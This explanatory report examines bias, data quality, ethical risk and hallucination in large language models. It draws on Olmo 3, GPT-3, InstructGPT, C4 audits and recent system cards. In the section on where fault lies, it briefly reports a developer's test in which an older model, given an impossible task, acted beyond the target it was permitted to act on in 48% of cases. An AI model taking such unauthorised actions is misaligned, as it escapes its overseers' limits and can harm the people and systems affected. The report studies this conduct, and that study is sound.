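# Bias, data quality, ethical risk and hallucination as obstacles to responsible large language models

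## How language models are made, and what the four problems are

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, then train it further to answer requests. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models trained this way. Since the first GPT models, four problems have made these systems hard to build and run responsibly: biased outputs, poor or improperly obtained training data, harm to users and third parties, and confident false statements, known as hallucinations. The model is one component of a product, and people make decisions at every stage of building it, though all four problems are often described as faults of the model.

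### Collecting text and training a model

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research body, published every stage for one family of models, so it is a convenient example, although commercial practice may differ. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their filters removed spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that a language classifier did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion, and the final training mixture drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number.

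Some of these cuts are routine cleaning, but others depend on judgments about what a model should learn from. The team scored each page's quality with a classifier that favours pages resembling certain question-and-answer and chat datasets over ordinary web text. One example setting drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes each page in the top 5% seven times. When collecting academic PDFs, the crawler did not bypass paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors which parts of the site to avoid. The filter for personal data in these PDFs considered the type of document, so a conference paper containing a name and an employer could stay, but a bank statement with the same details would be removed.

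In the next stage, pretraining, the text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average loss. The loss measures how well the network predicts the text, whether or not the text is accurate. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion from a mixture richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers. For the larger of the two models, with 32 billion weights, this training and a short stage on long documents took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

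Post-training took another nine days. It turns a network that continues text into one that responds to requests, and in Olmo 3 it had three steps. The network first learns from demonstrations of good answers, then from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and a reward, for example for a correct solution, strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Post-training data favour the annotators' norms of professionalism, risk and proper behaviour, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

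Developers evaluate the model during and after training. The strongest Olmo 3 model scored 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems but 30.9% on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame, so a single score for a model's overall ability would be misleading. Commercial developers also test for harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of its models, has sections on health, hallucinations, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and cases that users had flagged. Developers usually run such tests and report the results themselves. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several published results for its GPT-6 Astra model, raising some of them, after announcing the model on 3 September 2026.

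### One question through the finished product

Suppose an online gift shop rents a model from its developer and puts it on the shop's website as a gift adviser. The developer is then the provider, and the shop is the deployer. A customer types, "My neighbours are from Gondar in Ethiopia and have invited me to their daughter's wedding. What should I bring?"

The shop's software sends the model a system prompt ahead of the customer's question. This is a set of instructions that the customer normally cannot see. Here, it requires every answer to be cheerful, use fewer than eighty words, and recommend something from the catalogue. Hidden text like this can cause bias. *Position is Power* (2025) compares the effects of placing the same demographic information in the system prompt and in the user's message, and notes that any resulting bias is harder to find and correct because system prompts are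 opaque.

The next step is retrieval. The software searches the shop's catalogue and blog and adds what it finds to the text the model will work from. Here it finds a listing for a woven basket at £45 and a blog post about weddings abroad, whose only line on Ethiopia is that guests often give money. Retrieval can supply facts that are newer or more specific than anything in the model's weights. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites large reductions in hallucination from combining retrieval with fact-checking, but it also describes models that ignore or misuse the text they are given.

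The model now produces its reply one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before each pick, the software adjusts the probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become roughly 0.69 and 0.31. Low temperatures therefore make replies more consistent, including wrong ones. Since every token depends on those before it, an early mistake tends to persist. Once the reply has begun "In Gondar, guests traditionally bring", the likely continuation is an object, and a statement that the blog post mentions no such tradition has become improbable.

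So the customer reads that guests in Gondar traditionally bring a woven basket, and that the shop has a lovely one for £45. The interface shows this in a tidy box above a link to the blog post, which a hurried reader will take as proof. In the last stage, monitoring, the shop keeps logs and offers a thumbs-down button, but a customer who learns of the mistake at the wedding is unlikely to return to press it.

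The developer's tests would catch little of this. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations examine single prompts and responses and leave out the interface, the user and the setting. The shop may also have less protection than it assumes. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a business that connects to a model directly may not get the additional training and safeguards of the developer's own chat application, and the business then becomes responsible for safety.

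### The four problems

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model describes or treats people or viewpoints. If a parent asks for bedtime stories and every surgeon is a man and every nurse a woman, the model's descriptions are biased, which researchers call a representational harm. If a school's marking software gives lower marks to equally good essays by pupils from one background, its treatment of pupils is biased, which is called an allocational harm. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, define allocational harm as the unfair withholding of resources or opportunities from specific groups. They tested common bias measures on ten models and two allocation tasks, and found that measures based on average differences between groups did not reliably reveal who would lose out. For example, if every applicant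 in group A scores 70, while half of group B scores 90 and half scores 50, the averages are equal, but a cut-off at 80 gives every place to group B.

Data quality is the degree to which a training corpus is accurate, representative, free of duplicates and fit for its purpose. If dozens of travel sites have copied the same outdated bus timetable, a model trained on them will probably repeat the old departure times. Fitness for purpose is the hardest of these to judge, because experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) indicate that large models trained for long enough can do better when trained on unfiltered text than on filtered text. Data provenance is separate from quality and covers where the text came from and on what terms. For example, an accurate cookbook is still a problem if the developer had no right to copy it.

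Ethical risk is the chance that building or running a model wrongs someone, for example through injury, discrimination, defamation or loss of privacy. A user might type in a former classmate's name and get a reply containing her home address, taken from an old forum post. The address may well be correct, which makes disclosing it a worse violation of her privacy.

A hallucination is a plausible statement, given as fact, that is false or has no support in the source it is supposed to be based on. The basket is an example of the second kind, because the blog post does not mention baskets, though guests in Gondar may really bring them. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally. Under the criterion of faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the reference text does not support.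 Under the criterion of factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if the reference text contradicts one of its claims or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. A correct answer with a true detail added from elsewhere fails the faithfulness test and passes the factual one. The reverse happens when a model faithfully summarises an article that is wrong.

This affects the figures that developers and researchers publish. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labelling methods with human judgments of 900 answers, and found that methods close to strict faithfulness erred mostly by marking correct answers as hallucinations. Researchers also disagree about whether to count an admission of ignorance as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers on hallucination in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible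 error. They would exclude abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or a reply such as "I don't know", because it gives the reader a warning that a confident error does not.

The four problems also make one another worse, and a single sentence can be both stereotyped and false. When the training text says little about a group, the model tends to fill gaps about that group's customs with material about better-documented people. An English-only filter like the one in Olmo 3 removes pages in Amharic, the language in which many Ethiopians would describe their own weddings. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models did well on everyday questions about the United States and worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. It also describes replies about places in the Global South that rely on Western perspectives or are invented.

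In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had 108 people from 71 regions mark up 540 stories that six models had written about Indian communities. They found misrepresentations, including clichés and factual errors, in 88% of the stories. These were more common in less-resourced languages and in stories set on the outskirts of cities. Sparse data cannot fully explain the problem, because the models had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when writing stories. When asked direct questions based on the errors, they answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages.

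Models also guess at missing facts about their users. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers put stereotyped content into conversations and used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state, to see which group the model associated with the user. For one Llama model, this content raised the share of users the probe indicated as Asian from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. Asking the model directly about the user's identity hardly revealed the change, so an ordinary test of outputs could easily miss an assumption that is both biased and made up.

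### Where the fault lies

When a harmful output appears, which stage could have prevented it, and whose decision was that? Researchers, companies and lawmakers give two broad answers.

One answer is that the fault lies in the model and better models will remove it. The best evidence for this is a failure that disappears with a new generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will act beyond the target it has permission to act on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the finished product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures unauthorised action, not hallucination. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the advances carried over from Astra to the company's cheaper models. Fixing the weights also has a practical advantage,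 because the fix reaches every shop and school that uses the model, including those that write careless system prompts and never read their logs.

The other answer is that the fault lies in the organisations and rules around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of phishing, the fraudulent emails that lure people to harmful websites. The text of such an email is ordinary, and the page behind the link makes it malicious. The model never sees that page, so it could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. Defences therefore belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. However, the essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the argument to hold "less strongly" for bias, and they accept that studying models makes sense where people rely on wrong legal or medical advice.

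Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, goes further and disputes that a model's judgment is its own. People wrote the training text, ranked the outputs, drafted the guiding principles and set the test thresholds, and he argues that blaming the model shields all of them. He therefore wants incident reports to trace who decided what. He mainly criticises the frameworks that developers and legislators have written for catastrophic risks, so his argument has to be extended to cover a biased story or an invented fact. He also concedes that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated, which makes it harder to hold any one of them to account. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children and traces most of the harm to deployment, institutional practice, interaction design and misuse. A collection of incidents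 can show where products failed in use, but it is weaker evidence of how many of those failures a better model would have avoided.

The disagreement is partly about which question is being asked. Experiments can often show whether a different model would have prevented an output, but even if it would have, that doesn't settle who ought to have prevented it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar divide between traditional safety engineers, who assess a system in its context of use, and people who work on the most advanced models, who mostly study hazards that do not depend on any particular application. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects blanket rules in either direction and argues for choosing the level of intervention case by case.

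For hallucinations, at least, a test can help with the choice. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question again in about ten different wordings. If one of them gets the correct answer, the knowledge was accessible, and changing the prompt or settings may be enough, which a deployer can often do. If none does, the model probably needs an outside source or retraining. The gift shop could run this test on its question about Gondar in a few minutes. It could also delete the instruction to recommend something from the catalogue every time, which retraining by the developer would not remove.

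## GPT-3 in 2020: a developer reports its own model's biases

OpenAI's report on GPT-3 is an early case of a developer describing these problems in its own model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported the make-up of the training text, an error they had made in preparing it, and the results of tests for gender, racial and religious bias. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and no post-training. Its scores, like those of the other models of 2019 to 2022, are now out of date.

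### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had first responded to such risks by withholding a model. When it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version and kept back the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use large models to "generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment. It accepted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it mainly expected to gain time for discussion.

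In May it turned this into a staged release, publishing a version with 345 million weights and sharing two larger ones with partners in AI and security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a release of four model sizes over nine months. This approach caused some debate, but other researchers still recommend it.

It is hard to tell whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented any harm. Brown and colleagues monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misuse just after the GPT-2 announcement, but no successful misuse since. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful to fraudsters, which is closer to their own explanation. In either case, a slow release does not change the biases in a model's weights.

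### What GPT-3 learned from

For GPT-2, OpenAI had collected 8 million web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. The company treated this score as a sign that people had found a page interesting, "whether educational or funny". Karma measures popularity among Reddit users, which is only loosely related to accuracy.

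GPT-3's corpus included a larger collection of the same kind, called WebText2, and four other sources. The team did not sample them in proportion to their size:

| Source | Average passes through the source | Share of training text | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
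| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

If the sources had been sampled in proportion to their size, Common Crawl would have supplied 82% of the training text and WebText2 less than 4%. Brown and colleagues had found that lightly filtered Common Crawl was of lower quality than selected collections, so they drew more often on the sources they trusted. Repeating a source can cause overfitting, in which a network learns particular passages instead of general patterns, but they accepted a small amount of it in exchange for better text.

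The team also used its trusted sources, WebText, Wikipedia and books, to filter Common Crawl. A classifier learned to distinguish them from raw web pages and gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. Under the team's formula, the chance of keeping a page was 1/(2 − s)⁹. A page scoring 1 always stayed, one scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance, and one scoring 0.5 had less than 3%. Even a page scoring 0 had a one in 512 chance, because the team wanted to keep some text unlike the trusted sources. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Reddit votes therefore influenced the corpus twice, because they helped determine both which pages were in WebText2 and which examples of good pages the classifier learned from. Auditors of C4, another filtered corpus, later examined whose writing such rules remove.

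Another data problem is that many test questions are on the web, and a model that has seen them in training may score higher than it deserves. Before training, the team searched the data for 13-word sequences that also occurred in its tests, and removed each match with 200 characters around it. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this only when it analysed the remaining overlaps, and by then retraining was too expensive. GPT-3 had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, each equal to a full day at a million billion operations per second.

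Instead, the team removed every possibly affected question from each test and compared the score on the rest with the original. This flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed. The team put an asterisk beside two results. The score fell by three percentage points on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, and by 2.6% on Winograd, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The team dropped several other tests, which the training text contained almost in full. This repair is reasonable but incomplete because, as the team acknowledged, the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those removed. The error came from data handling and stayed in the model because of the cost of computing.

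### Gender, race and religion

The team tested for gender bias by giving GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and comparing the probabilities of a male word and a female word coming next. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. Bankers, legislators and sheriffs leaned strongly male, while nurses, midwives and receptionists leaned female. The team then averaged log(P(female)/P(male)) over all the occupations, where 0 would mean no leaning. The average was −1.11. If the logarithms are natural, the male word was typically about three times as likely as the female word.

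The actual mix of men and women in these jobs may explain some of this, but it less easily explains a second result. With openings such as "The competent detective was a", the average moved to −2.14, which means male words were about eight and a half times as likely as female ones. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective. The occupations were identical, so GPT-3 must have associated competence itself with men.

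The team also generated 800 continuations for each of several prompts, such as "He was very" and "She was very", and counted the descriptive words in them. "Beautiful" occurred 158 times with female pronouns, compared with an average of about 24 for all words. The words most skewed towards men were more varied, including "large", "lazy" and "fantastic".

For race, the openings followed the pattern "The Asian man was very", and a dictionary scored each associated word from −100 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). Across seven models of different sizes, "Asian" ranked highest in three and "Black" ranked lowest in five, with slightly smaller differences in the larger models. Brown and colleagues cautioned that the openings themselves made race the subject and that the method counts words without regard to context. A passage condemning slavery would therefore lower the score for "Black".

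To test for religious bias, the GPT-3 team prompted the model with openings such as "Christians are". "Terrorism" was among the ten words most characteristic of the model's text about Islam, along with "fasting" and "prophet". The ten for Christianity included "ignorant" and "judgmental", and those for Buddhism included "wisdom" and "enlightenment". The team concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". They called the analysis preliminary and did not try to remove the biases.

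Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, followed up the result for Islam. They had GPT-3 complete "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. The weapons and settings varied, so the model was not just repeating a few headlines. With "Christians" the share of violent completions was roughly 13–15%. When given the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", GPT-3 answered "terrorist" 23% of the time. The worst result they highlighted for another group was "money" for "Jewish", at 5%.

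The method crudely counted a completion as violent if it contained any of a list of keywords, even as part of a longer word. The list included "shot" and "ax", so one published completion, in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka", would count as violent. But such false matches should occur in completions about every religion, so they cannot easily explain a gap of about 50 points.

Abid and colleagues then tried adding a flattering sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." The share of violent completions fell to 46% on average across 50 adjectives, and to 20% with the best six. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it turned the stories towards money. A deployer would have to add such a sentence for every mention of Muslims, and it would only partly hide an association the model learned in pretraining.

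### Bigger models and human ratings

A larger network usually predicts its training text better, including the text's mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They used them to look for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text. To a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

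The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. A reply such as "no comment" counted as truthful, but only 21% of this model's answers were both true and informative. The largest models of that period were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

The choice of questions partly explains GPT-3's low score. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded any it consistently got right, which left 437 of the final 817. But larger models also did worse than smaller ones in other model families. They did better on ordinary trivia questions written in the same form, so awkward wording is an unlikely cause. Lin and colleagues expected training with a goal other than imitating web text to improve truthfulness more than enlarging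 the network would.

OpenAI soon tried such training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became the reward in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

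In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT added invented content in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The gain on TruthfulQA is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, but in their results section they call the improvements "small but significant" and report that one of the smallest models did slightly worse than before. InstructGPT also tended to accept false assumptions in questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The team suspected that the training examples had included too few such questions.

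When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic (insulting or hateful) outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, so its greater ability to follow instructions helps malicious deployers as well as careful ones.

InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on bias, and asking it to be respectful made its score worse. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in a way that can reveal a stereotype, and calculated how evenly the model divided its probability between them. If one sentence gets a share p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even split and about 0.47 bits for a split of 90 to 10. They took lower entropy to mean more bias. They also noticed that the model had come to favor one sentence more strongly whether or not its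 choice was stereotyped, so the test may partly have measured confidence.

Human ratings did little to reduce bias, probably because a contractor who ranks several answers to one question can spot an invented fact or an insult, but cannot see that the answers would have been different if the question had used another name. Their ratings of harm had a similar limit. The team first asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

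### Do word associations predict unfair treatment?

The tests on GPT-3 measured which words the model associated with a group. A university that uses a model to assess applicants needs to know whether it will score applicants from different groups differently, and researchers have found that word associations are a poor predictor of this.

The early evidence came from older systems. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compares bias in finished applications with a widely used test of how closely a system associates words for groups with other words. The two rose together only in very restricted settings. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the association test used a different dataset from the application test. But part of the mismatch came from testing for different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between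 Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the 2020 comparison with the same words in both tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out what a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or none for detecting hate speech.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares three simple tests of bias involving gender and occupation with three realistic tasks for models that answer requests: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and English exercises. Of seven models, the one that was least biased on the simple tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance.

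*Bias after Prompting* (2025) provides evidence that biases in pretrained models can carry over into tasks set by prompting. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) calls the earlier findings mixed, with stronger links in some studies of prompting and summarising than in studies of models trained further for one task.

The most direct recent test, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), gave eight current models Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. It measured association by having each model divide 100 points of probability among universities or types of school of different status. In seven of the eight models, elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones, by more than chance would explain. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62 points.

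The same models then scored matching applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that differed only in the applicants' names. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the study's preset limit for a practically small effect. Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between association and unequal scoring across the models was 0.20, but with only eight models the true value could be quite different.

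Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) returned to anti-Muslim bias in *MIRAGE* and found much more unequal treatment. Six leading models made simulated decisions on tasks including loans, hiring and content moderation. With identical evidence, outcomes for Muslim and non-Muslim cases differed by 9 to 22 percentage points. Existing changes to the prompt reduced biased completions but left most of this gap, so a deployer who checked only the completions would have thought the problem was solved.

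The two experiments used different groups and tasks, so neither refutes the other. In the first, there was a strong association but almost no unequal treatment. In the second, unequal treatment persisted even after biased completions fell. Finding out whether decisions are biased therefore requires testing the decisions themselves, as correspondence audits of hiring do.

### Bias in current system cards

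Developers now report bias results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, both when a question has too little information to answer and when it has enough.

The bias section in OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports a single test, of what the company calls first-person fairness: whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to what their names suggest about them. When OpenAI introduced the method, it covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and acknowledged that it had mainly studied English conversations and common American names. The test is closer to real use than asking a model for the next word after "The detective was a". But it only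 looks for bias against users, so it can miss bias against other people, such as a rejected job applicant who may never have used the system.

Political bias is now measured separately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and applies an automated test to six models. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A Claude model did the grading, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Llama 4's results differed most between the two graders, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite replies that did not address the request. Some of the gap between models may therefore come from the choice of grader.

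OpenAI built its own test for political bias from realistic ChatGPT prompts. The Decoder reported that the company found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and some bias in fewer than 0.01% of real responses. Those figures depend on OpenAI's definition of bias and exclude behaviour tied to web search. Retrieved text can affect bias, at least religious bias. When Mohammad and Sheikh supplied their models with news of recent conflicts, anti-Muslim bias rose by 18–27%.

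## Training data: the C4 web corpus and the Anthropic book settlement

OpenAI described how it filtered GPT-3's training text but did not release the text, so outsiders could not examine what the filters had removed. They could do so with the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train their T5 and Switch Transformer models. Many later developers also trained on it. The main questions about C4 concern data quality, especially who decides what counts as good text. A later lawsuit against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, concerned data provenance, because the company had taken millions of books from pirate sites.

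### C4's filters

Google had published scripts for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a copy online and published an audit of it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They also released two less filtered versions, which show how much the last filter removed.

Raffel and colleagues, who built C4, first kept only pages that a language classifier identified as English with at least 99% confidence. They then deleted every line that did not end in closing punctuation, such as a full stop, and every line of fewer than three words. This removes menus and buttons, but it would also remove most song lyrics and many chat messages. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a layout. They also dropped any page with a curly bracket, because such brackets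 are common in computer code and rare in prose. When a run of three sentences occurred more than once, they kept only one copy.

Another filter removed any page containing even one term from a blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list includes "sex", so the filter could remove a health service's page on sex education even if the page passed every other filter.

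The other filters reduced 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million. The blocklist removed another 30 million, which was less than 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the remaining tokens. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

### Whose text stayed in

The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, and another patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked high. Many patents come from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates these by machine. Such offices accounted for more than a tenth of the patents in C4, although some of their patents may have come with a human translation. Software extracted the text of some older patents from scanned paper, a process that introduces spelling mistakes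 and leaves out words. C4 was meant to contain natural English, but it included a good deal of text produced by machine translation or scanning software.

About half of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where an author lives, because many sites rent server space abroad, but the gap is very large.

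Dodge and colleagues also looked for a link between the corpus and a model's bias. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model based on T5. Each question required a choice between people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more than most other groups. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's, so a different mix of sites might produce a less biased model. The researchers did not train models on different mixes, so their evidence for a causal link is only correlational.

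The blocklist removed a lot of harmless text. The team grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to occur on removed pages. In a small sample of these pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

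To compare dialects, the team used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets, matched to US census data, to recognise how English varies with the racial and ethnic make-up of an area. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Part of the reason may be that the list contains slurs that some groups have reclaimed, and it filters out pages containing them even when the use is friendly. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English, 0.07% in African American English and 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English.

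The blocklist was not the main reason for this shortage, since African American English would still have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without it. Most of the shortage came from who publishes on the web, which pages Common Crawl collects, and perhaps the language and punctuation filters, which may reject informal writing. The classifier may also have missed some pages because it was trained on tweets.

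Every quality filter needs an example of good text or a rule for bad text, and the choice favours some people's language over others'. C4's builders took their rule from a list made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but removing every page that contains the word also removes pages about health and law. Filters that learn from examples also favour some people's language. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

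Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text. This advice is easier to follow now that experiments indicate large models can perform better when trained on unfiltered text, though developers then have to deal with hateful or sexual material during post-training.

### Repeated text and memorisation

When a passage occurs a thousand times in a corpus, training raises its probability each time, and the network may eventually reproduce it word for word. This repetition wastes training and risks exposing personal data or copyrighted text.

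Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. C4's deduplication rule checked for repeated runs of three sentences, so a single repeated sentence could get through. They trained three models, each with 1.5 billion weights: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. When generating text without a prompt, the model trained on the original C4 copied more than 1% of its output verbatim from its training text. The other two produced memorised text about ten times less often, and they needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Removing copies therefore had no obvious drawback, unlike word filtering, which had excluded some people's writing.

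*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a second test of the same three models, which confirmed the reduction but showed that the models still memorised the passages repeated most often in the original corpus. This is probably because any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a copy. For example, definitions differ on whether two rental contracts that are identical except for the names are duplicates.

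Deduplication of training data spread quickly. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the developers of almost every larger model known at the time either removed duplicates or disclosed too little about their data to show whether they had.

### Why Anthropic wanted books

Dodge and colleagues thought it likely that C4 contained copyrighted text, but they did not measure how much. Bartz v. Anthropic tested whether a developer may use such text and how the developer may obtain it. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, three authors whose books Anthropic had copied, sued the company in August 2024. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history based partly on internal company documents. At that stage of the case, Judge William Alsup had to interpret disputed facts in the authors' favour.

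Anthropic had concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-class model. Its customers wanted Claude to write accurately and compellingly, and published books have well-organised facts, developed arguments and edited prose. The company could have built such a model without books by paying for writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity for more training. Because a model needs billions of words, even a mixture of mostly other text required hundreds of thousands of books.

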